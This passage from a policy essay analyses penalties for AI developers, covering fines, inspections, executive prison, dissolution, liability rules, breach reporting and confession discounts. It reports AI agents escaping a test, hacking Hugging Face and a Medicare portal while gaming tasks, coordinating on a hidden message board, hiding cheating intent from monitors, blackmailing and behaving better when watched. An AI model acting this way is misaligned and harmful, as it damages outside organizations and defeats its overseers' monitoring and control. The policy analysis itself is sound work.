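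A court order is harder to treat as a price than a fine is, because a judge can keep increasing the penalty until the company obeys. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security ask the Attorney General to sue after a violation or when the department believes one is about to occur. For a rich company, that power may matter more than the daily fine.

### The proposed fines and the money at stake

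A company at the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model. Few companies could keep paying the maximum fine for defying an order, which is $20 million a day, or about 15 times that revenue.

The largest developers are in a different position. Anthropic told US regulators that its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Such "run rates" project a recent period's sales over a whole year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Anthropic's recorded revenue, a firmer basis, was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

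| Company | Revenue a day | $20 million a day, as a share of revenue | $1 million, as time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Kill Switch Act's threshold | $1.4 million | 1,460% | 18 hours |
| OpenAI, November run rate | $137 million | 15% | 11 minutes |
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue | $185 million | 11% | 8 minutes |
| Anthropic, October run rate | $222 million | 9% | 6 minutes |

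California's law and the House discussion draft that the Washington Examiner described both include a fine of $1 million per violation. That amount is therefore trivial for these companies unless officials can count one launch as many violations.

Revenue overstates what a company gains by defying an order, because running a model costs money and some customers would switch to the company's older models. If an order put all of OpenAI's revenue at risk, the maximum daily fine would exceed the gain from defying it if OpenAI kept less than 15 cents of each dollar after paying the costs that a shutdown would save. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and the maximum fine, charged every day for a quarter, would increase that loss by about 14%. Anthropic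 returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It also has $70 billion of computing bills due within 12 months, about ten times a full year of maximum fines.

The fines for skipping a safety review look weaker. S. 2938, the Senate bill on federal testing, would fine companies at least $1 million a day, and Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a broader proposal with the same minimum. At that rate, three weeks would cost $21 million. If launching three weeks early raised OpenAI's revenue by 1% for a year, the company would take in an extra $500 million. Even if it kept only 5% of that as profit, the $25 million would exceed the fine. Officials could charge more than the minimum, but a company can't know beforehand that they will.

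Fixed fines also lose force as companies grow. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, so a fixed fine shrank by more than 90% relative to the company's sales. Anthropic warned in its filing that growth could slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The European Union avoids the problem by setting its maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is about 11 days' revenue for any large developer. For OpenAI that would be about $1.5 billion, as much as 75 days of the largest American daily fine.

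### Do inspections work better than punishment?

The most thorough review of what deters companies is by Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 106 studies of offences ranging from pollution to price-fixing. The table gives its average results for companies from studies that made comparisons at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Results from studies that compared groups are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread, so they can't be compared directly with the other results, which are correlations.

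| Approach | Type of result | Average effect | Results averaged | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Groups compared | 0.02 | 5 | No |
| Punishment | Groups compared | 0.20 | 5 | No |
| Punishment | Correlation | 0.08 | 10 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Groups compared | 0.87 | 8 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | −0.06 | 18 | No |
| Combined measures | Correlation | 0.11 | 6 | Yes |

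"Regulatory policy" here means mainly inspections, but also an agency's budget and staff. It had the largest effect in one set of studies and none in the other. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation might provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that inspectors find violations and often visit companies they already suspect, so places with more inspections can appear to have more offending. Combined measures, such as inspections and the threat of prosecution, had the most consistent effect, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

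Two years later, much of the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis using 80 results from 58 studies. They again found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation, backed by several other kinds of enforcement. Because the two analyses share researchers and draw on the same literature, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

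The underlying data are poor. Of the 25 averages in the Campbell review, only four were statistically significant, and most rested on fewer than ten studies. Older studies tended to find stronger deterrence than newer ones. In the two categories where the reviewers could compare designs, experiments found weaker effects than other studies did, which suggests some of the apparent deterrence came from weak methods. No national count of corporate crime exists to check the results against. The failure to find an effect of punishment may therefore mean that fines don't deter companies, that the fines were too small and rare to matter, or that nobody has measured their effect well.

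The criminologist John Braithwaite nevertheless finds the conclusions credible within those limits. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), he singles out increased inspections as a way to deter violations by detecting them, and says the open question is how to combine punishment with persuasion. He also doubts that researchers should concentrate on counting corporate crimes, because policymakers care more about deaths and injuries than about compliance with safety law for its own sake. Similarly, an AI developer could file every required report on time and still release a dangerous model.

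Some of the best evidence for inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some businesses in hazardous industries at random for inspection. Random selection meant that the results were not skewed by inspectors choosing the worst offenders. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared these businesses with similar ones that had not been inspected and found that injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection. AI inspectors would have a harder job than factory inspectors, who can recognise an unguarded machine when they see one. They would have to read test results and computer logs, and experts still disagree about which results show that a model is dangerous.

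### A model of fines for copying AI models

Economists have begun to apply the theory of fines to AI companies. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that trains its AI on the answers of a rival's AI, the practice that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets. Such copying is a different offence from launching without approval, but the decision is similar, because copying more improves the company's product and makes it more likely to be caught.

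In the model, an established developer sells access to an AI system at a fixed price. A newcomer buys n units of its output and trains on them. Quality improves with n, but by less each time, and never reaches the original's. Customers then choose between the two by price and quality. With probability d(n), which rises as the newcomer copies more, a regulator catches it, fines it S and forces it out of the market. Its expected profit is:

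sales × (1 − d(n)) − S × d(n) − cost of buying the output

Sen and colleagues prove that some finite fine always stops the copying completely. When customers' concern for quality is spread evenly and the original's price is fairly low, the fine must be at least the price times the size of the market, divided by the chance of detecting even the smallest amount of copying. This has the same form as the g ÷ p rule. If price times market size is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine must be at least $20 billion.

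A finite fine can therefore still be more than the newcomer could ever pay, since the economic model sets no limit on its ability to pay. The required fine also depends heavily on detection. In one version, where the chance of detection follows a standard curve for time to failure, doubling the amount of copying needed for reliable detection more than doubles the fine. Sen and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that copiers often spread their questions over thousands of accounts and adapt when the developer blocks them. If detection is unreliable, Sen and colleagues consider fines ineffective and suggest that the developer undercut the copy by selling a smaller, cheaper model of its own.

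Stopping all copying also means the established developer can charge customers more, because it no longer has to compete with the newcomer. The model leaves out harm from copies that lack the original's safeguards, though that harm is the main reason lawmakers give for a penalty. It is a theory about two companies and uses no data on real ones, so it is more useful for showing what a fine depends on than for suggesting an amount.

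### Prison for executives

A company can insure an executive against lawsuits or reimburse her for some fines, but she must serve any prison sentence herself. Personal liability therefore puts some of the penalty on the person who decides to deploy. The Kill Switch Act's fines apply only to companies, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would also send individuals to prison.

A study of nineteenth-century New England banks provides good evidence that managers take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. A failed bank's creditors could pursue its managers' personal wealth, often including what their wives had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021) that banks whose managers married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more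 heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The study doesn't show how managers would respond to the threat of prison.

The evidence on punishment in general is weaker. Simpson and colleagues averaged 17 results on how punishment affects offending by individuals in companies, and found effects close to zero. But the effect may vary between people. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business-school students whether they would commit offences such as price-fixing in invented situations. The threat of sanctions made little difference to those who thought the act seriously wrong, since they would not have done it anyway, but it influenced those with weaker moral objections. An executive who regards a safety review as pointless paperwork would be more like the second group.

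Prosecutors also have to prove what an executive knew. In a large company, one engineer may have seen the worrying test result, a lawyer may have read the rule, and the executive who approved the launch may have seen neither. Congress tried to solve this problem for financial reports with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to certify the reports personally. Wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

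An AI law could require a named executive to certify before each launch that the company had the necessary approval. This would leave less room for dispute than certifying company accounts, which involve many judgements, because an approval either exists or doesn't. Certification would help less with a ban on superintelligence, because an executive could honestly believe that the model didn't meet the definition.

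American food and drug law makes senior managers criminally liable for violations they had the power to prevent, even if they knew nothing about them. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg-company executives to three months each over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Sentences for such offences are short because prosecutors don't have to prove intent. A three-month sentence that executives expect may deter them more than a 20-year maximum that prosecutors can rarely obtain, but it would also punish some executives who had done little wrong.

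Even when prosecutors win convictions, they may not reach the most senior people. American courts sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years over the emissions fraud. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, who denied wrongdoing and stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Most leading American AI executives live in the United States, so they would find it harder to avoid trial.

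### Dissolving the company

The heaviest penalty in any of the proposals is the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk. No company could treat that as a routine business expense. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. At that valuation, even a 1% chance of dissolution would cost its shareholders an expected $15 billion, nearly as much as the company's third-quarter revenue.

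The threat of a penalty that could destroy a company deters its managers only if they believe a government would impose it. Arthur Andersen's collapse made American prosecutors wary of charging large companies. The firm had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice. It was already losing clients, and the conviction ended its auditing business. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, too late to save the firm. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion over failures that let drug cartels launder money, and prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might harm the economy.

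The fear that convicting companies will destroy them may be exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Dissolution, however, would deliberately close a company whose models other businesses, and perhaps the government itself, rely on. Officials would probably be more willing to suspend one model for six months, and executives would have more reason to believe that threat.

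Closing a company also leaves its models behind. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The new agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but a company that broke only the pause on advanced AI might own valuable models well short of superintelligence. Unless the law says who takes charge of those weights, closing a company for one unauthorized deployment could transfer a dangerous model to a less careful owner.

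## Containment breaches and the problem of punishing what nobody intended

Containment breaches, unlike product launches, happen without anyone deciding on them. A breach may begin when an engineer switches off a monitor, a team overlooks an alarm, or an AI agent goes somewhere nobody had thought to forbid. The threat of punishment can influence the engineer directly and the team through its employer, but it is much less clear that it can influence the agent.

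### Intent, negligence and strict liability

Laws differ in how much fault they require. A person acts with *intent* if they mean to do the forbidden act, and with *recklessness* if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone noticed the risk. Under *strict liability*, whoever carries out an activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful.

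Suppose an engineer switches off the monitoring on a test because it slows her work. She doesn't want the model to escape, but she does mean to switch off the monitor, so the law can punish that act without waiting for any harm. She also has time to think about the penalty. The offence is hard to define, though, because testers often have good reasons to remove safeguards. If a model refuses to attempt a hack, testers learn little about how well it can hack. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, describes 122 test runs in July 2026 for which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. In ten runs, agents did things that nobody had authorised, such as inventing identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. A law against removing safeguards would therefore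 need an exception for approved tests, with conditions on the approval.

A careless team is harder to influence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests, after a configuration error left some test machines connected to the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed. A threat of punishment could have worked only by persuading the company beforehand to pay for a second check, as with the technician who forgot to restore the network filter.

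American judges often define reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a second check on the network costs $200,000 for a series of tests and cuts the chance of a breach from 2% to 0.5%. If a breach would do $50 million of harm, the check prevents an expected $750,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. A company that cares only about money would pay for the check under either negligence or strict liability.

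The remaining 0.5% chance still represents $250,000 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule the victims bear it, because the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability the company bears it, and will cancel any series of tests worth less than $450,000 to it. Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can therefore make people do less of a dangerous activity, as well as do it more carefully. Cancelling the tests is useful if they are pointless, but harmful if they would have revealed a dangerous ability before launch.

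Negligence also requires a court to decide what counts as reasonable care, and norms for AI testing are still emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous* argues that courts should impose it by treating advanced AI like other activities whose risks no amount of care can remove. Blasting with explosives is the classic example.

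When an AI agent crosses a limit that nobody told it to cross, there may be no intent or negligence to punish. Strict liability would still make the developer pay, up to the limit of its assets, which would give it a reason to contain its agents better or run fewer dangerous tests.

### Six weeks of warnings

The July 2026 attack on the hosting site Hugging Face combined a deliberate choice, missed warnings and conduct that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was using a standard set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit security flaws. It chose to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Between 8 and 13 July, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, and no human directed the attack.

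OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI had been receiving warnings for about six weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders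 handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI also had a published warning. As Seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, reported that agents looked for flaws other than the ones they had been assigned. One model captured 210 of the hidden codes that mark success, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw. Using the wrong flaw in a test program is very different from attacking another company, though, so the events of May and June are stronger evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

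The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. The agents also reached user accounts on two other services, as well as OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

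Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later. A penalty for hiding the attack could not have changed what OpenAI did before 20 July, because it didn't know its agents were involved. Better monitoring might have made a difference. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that, by OpenAI's account, its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

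The developer arguably has the main responsibility for prevention, because it controls the agents and the test environment. Hugging Face could also have acted sooner, since its security software recognized the attack but failed to alert the on-call team. But being able to prevent a break-in doesn't give the victim a legal duty to do so.

### Prosecutors, state attorneys general and the California suit

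Prosecutors would struggle to fit the attack into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote with human hackers in mind. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, point to a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. They argue that testing a model skilled at hacking with its safeguards off and an outside connection could count as reckless.

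The weak point in that argument is that the provision requires the access to be intentional, even though the damage can be reckless. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and disabled computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to do damage. But Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. British prosecutors would face a similar problem, because the basic hacking offence there requires intent to gain unauthorized access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that goes on to hack.

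Even an uncertain threat of prosecution may encourage some care. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it, because the record could help rebut a charge of recklessness. An employee who has to sign such a record may think harder about the test.

Civil claims don't depend on intent in the same way. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that they would most likely depend on whether the developer took precautions against foreseeable harm, and that further incidents would make such harm easier to call foreseeable. The next company whose agents escape will therefore have a weaker case than OpenAI had for calling the harm unforeseeable.

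By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This is also the basic case for making a company liable.

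The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

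California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be far larger if the court counts each misleading statement to the public as a violation. California's courts counted deceptive communications this way in a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty.

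### The Medicare breach and the delay

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government revealed the hack in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

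Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Officials were furious that disclosure had taken months, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra too.

Even when a breach is accidental, a company that discovers it chooses whether to report it, and the threat of a penalty can influence that choice. But it is hard to know when the company found out. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying that reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months, so some of the delay in reporting such incidents may come from slow discovery. A deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of a breach gives it no reason to search faster, and may discourage it from searching.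 A deadline that starts at the breach would encourage companies to look, but would also penalize a company whose agents were unusually hard to trace.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July attack?

A "covered incident" triggers the reporting duty and shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act. The July attack did not cause enough deaths or damage to qualify on those grounds. It could still qualify as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. But the bill doesn't cover events during red-teaming (attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

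On one reading, the attack would not count, because the agents broke into Hugging Face while working on tasks from ExploitGym, which is plainly a structured test. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. "Other structured testing" must therefore include tests that lack at least one of these features, and the missing feature could be the controlled environment.

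On the other reading, the test did not extend to Hugging Face's servers, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and its servers were not a test environment. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" could cover only tests controlled in roughly the way red-teaming is. This reading also suits the purpose of the exclusion, which is presumably to spare companies from reporting every misbehaviour they deliberately provoke in a laboratory.

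The first reading is closer to the wording, but the second makes the law more coherent. The available text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably weren't considering a model that escapes its test. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

The exclusion might not protect OpenAI for what happened earlier, because the agents began using the message board and reaching the internet during training, and it is not clear that training a model counts as testing it. If a court decided that OpenAI became aware of a covered incident on 31 May, its report would have been due by 15 June. By 20 July the report would have been 35 days late, for which the act's ordinary maximum fine is $70 million. OpenAI could reply that one team's observations did not make the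 company aware of a loss of control. If it became aware only on 20 July, its disclosure the next day was well within the deadline and it would owe nothing for failing to report.

Another problem is that the bill applies to companies that earn revenue from a model they offer to others, while the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal use only. OpenAI earns enough from its other models to be covered, but a lawyer could argue that the reporting duty applies only to those models.

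California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the 2026 incidents they studied would fall outside the state's definitions. The two laws could therefore miss many escapes during tests, when developers most often reduce safeguards.

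### Does liability make organizations more careful?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because American states have repeatedly changed how easily patients can sue. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and five found limited evidence of one. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), however, Zabinski and Black compared hospitals in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals elsewhere, and found that patient safety gradually worsened after the caps.

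Liability may lead people to protect themselves from lawsuits without making anyone safer. In American military hospitals, patients on active duty could not sue over their treatment, but their family members could. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the extra care given to patients who could sue therefore probably protected doctors more than patients. An AI company could respond to liability in the same way, by producing safety documents that help in court but do nothing to contain a model.

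Doctors may also respond weakly to the threat of damages because most have insurance, and their premiums usually depend little on their own claims history. A developer that pays its own damages should feel that threat more.

Industrial accidents allow a comparison between negligence and strict liability. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced injured workers' negligence suits with compensation schemes that made employers pay regardless of fault. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. A likely explanation is that factory owners could put guards on machines, while coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms that supervisors rarely visited. Making employers pay did little good where they couldn't control the danger cheaply, and more generous compensation may have made miners less cautious.

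A developer controls its own test machines much as a factory owner controls a factory, which is a reason to hold the developer strictly liable when a model escapes. But an AI agent that works for days without supervision is more like a miner whose employer can't easily watch him work. In that case, strict liability would help most if it led the developer to install better monitoring.

### Does it make them hide accidents?

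Liability gives an organization a reason to conceal an accident as well as to prevent one. Suppose a breach that becomes known costs the company L, and a breach that it hides has a probability q of coming to light, after which the company pays L plus a penalty F for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper only if:

F > L × (1 − q) ÷ q

If liability is $50 million and a fifth of hidden breaches are discovered, the extra penalty for hiding one must exceed $200 million. If lawmakers double the liability, they must also double that penalty, or more companies will hide breaches.

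Biology laboratories have not always reported accidents, even when the law required it. In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from her work. The university was required to tell federal authorities immediately but did so only in April 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The authorities suspended its research on dangerous germs, and in 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million. One case can't show how often laboratories fail to report.

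Fear can lead employees to hide accidents from their managers. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses were less afraid to admit mistakes. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) found that construction firms with a poor safety climate left 81% of the injuries they should have recorded out of their official records, while firms with a good one left out 47%. Neither study isolates the effect of legal liability, but both suggest that a low number of reported incidents may be a bad sign. If regulators punish OpenAI for its 80 incidents but not a rival that has counted only five, companies may start counting less carefully.

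### Can the agent itself be deterred?

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024) that threats could work on an AI agent even though blaming it makes no sense. They discuss acts that would be crimes if a person committed them, but for which no human deserves punishment. In their example, an AI trading agent manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts. They propose a system separate from criminal law to deter such agents. An agent that calculates costs and benefits may fit Becker's economic model better than any human offender does, because it can treat a sanction simply as a cost.

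If such an agent has a 40% chance of earning a reward of 1 by breaking a limit, and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter it. But the agent could respond by becoming harder to detect. If it cuts the chance of detection to 1%, the penalty has to exceed 40.

Some human offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping, which criminologists call *restrictive deterrence*. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that if the only available sanction is a penalty during training, it may teach the model to evade detection. Baker and colleagues demonstrated this risk at OpenAI in 2025. They penalized a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning stopped revealing the intention. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend that developers avoid penalizing the signals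 they use for monitoring. They also caution that training a model and frightening a person may work through quite different mechanisms.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) go further in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper on American defence, where they write that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". They give little support for this beyond noting that such a system would have different motivations from people, and they are not responding to Nerantzi and Sartor.

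Few experiments have varied the odds or size of a penalty for a language model. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage an imaginary share portfolio under pressure and gave it an illegal tip. It often traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. It did so less often when the researchers described a higher risk of being caught, much as research on human offenders would predict.

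Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) varied the severity of the penalty by having models play a game in which the option with the most points came with a stated amount of "pain". In at least some versions of the game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly avoided the pain once its stated intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided it however mild it was. These penalties existed only as words in a prompt, so the models may have been imitating how people write about pain or prison. Both experiments also used models that are now well out of date.

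More recent evidence suggests that observation can improve a model's behaviour without making it more honest. In office simulations that Lynch and colleagues described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. After the 2026 test incidents, Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. If agents behave well mainly when they detect a test, regulators could approve a model that behaves differently in use.

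Clear limits may work better than threats. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when they added signs that an attack was unauthorized, even without mentioning a penalty. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents declined to join in, and at least one described the attack as unethical. Others noted that it was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when they cannot complete a task by permitted means, so an agent that gives up no longer always loses its reward.

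## Ways to make detection likelier and punishment quicker

Government inspectors can find some violations at AI companies, but they are unlikely to see an engineer copying a file. Her colleagues are more likely to notice, the developer's computers can record it, and she knows what she did. Lawmakers and employers can therefore pay informants, keep better records and reward confessions. They can also punish small violations within days, though trials of that approach have had mixed results.

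### A lower penalty for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lower the penalty for a confession should be. An offender who stays silent expects to pay the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty, s. The government can therefore offer anyone who confesses a certain penalty of:

r = p × s

or slightly less. Suppose the fine for an offence is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A company that confesses should pay just under $20 million. Confessing then costs it slightly less than silence, so it confesses. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so the rule deters as many companies. The government saves the expense of investigating those that confess, and a cautious company exchanges a gamble for a known bill. An early confession can also limit the damage, as when a factory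 admits a toxic spill in time for someone to contain it.

The discount for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates. It should be 80% of the fine when the chance of detection is 20%, but only 10% once investigators have a 90% chance of proving the case. Confessions also save little where checking has to continue anyway. Police need just as many officers beside a road when some drivers admit to speeding, and a developer still has to monitor its weights after an employee confesses.

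The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act makes voluntary disclosure one of six factors that officials must consider when setting a fine. A company can't tell beforehand whether disclosure would cut its fine by 80% or 5%. Kaplow and Shavell thought discounts for self-reporting were often too small in practice, even where offenders who stayed silent had a good chance of escaping. The bill does reduce the informal penalties for reporting, because it exempts nonpublic information in a company's submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

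The AI Incident Reporting Act may be too generous by the same standard. A developer could pay nothing for an incident if its own report were the only evidence, which would weaken its incentive to prevent incidents. That may be acceptable as a way to learn about near misses, which have done no harm. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, officials must also accept reports with incomplete facts and let developers add to them, which removes one excuse for waiting to report.

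Informal sanctions, such as losing a career, can stop an individual from confessing even if she would receive a complete pardon. Suppose an engineer has copied a model's weights to a private drive and considers losing her career as bad as four years in prison. If she stays silent, she has a 20% chance of being caught, losing her career and serving ten years, so her expected loss is equivalent to 0.2 × (4 + 10), or 2.8 years in prison. If she confesses, she is certain to lose her career, which is equivalent to four years even if prosecutors forgive everything. A pardon would persuade her to confess only if her chance of being caught were above about 29%.

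Her employer could change that calculation by promising that anyone who quickly returns copied files will keep a job without access to model weights. Kaplow and Shavell note that employers can reduce the need for surveillance and the number of dismissals by being more lenient with staff who admit to drug use or pilfering than with staff they catch.

### Leniency for cartels

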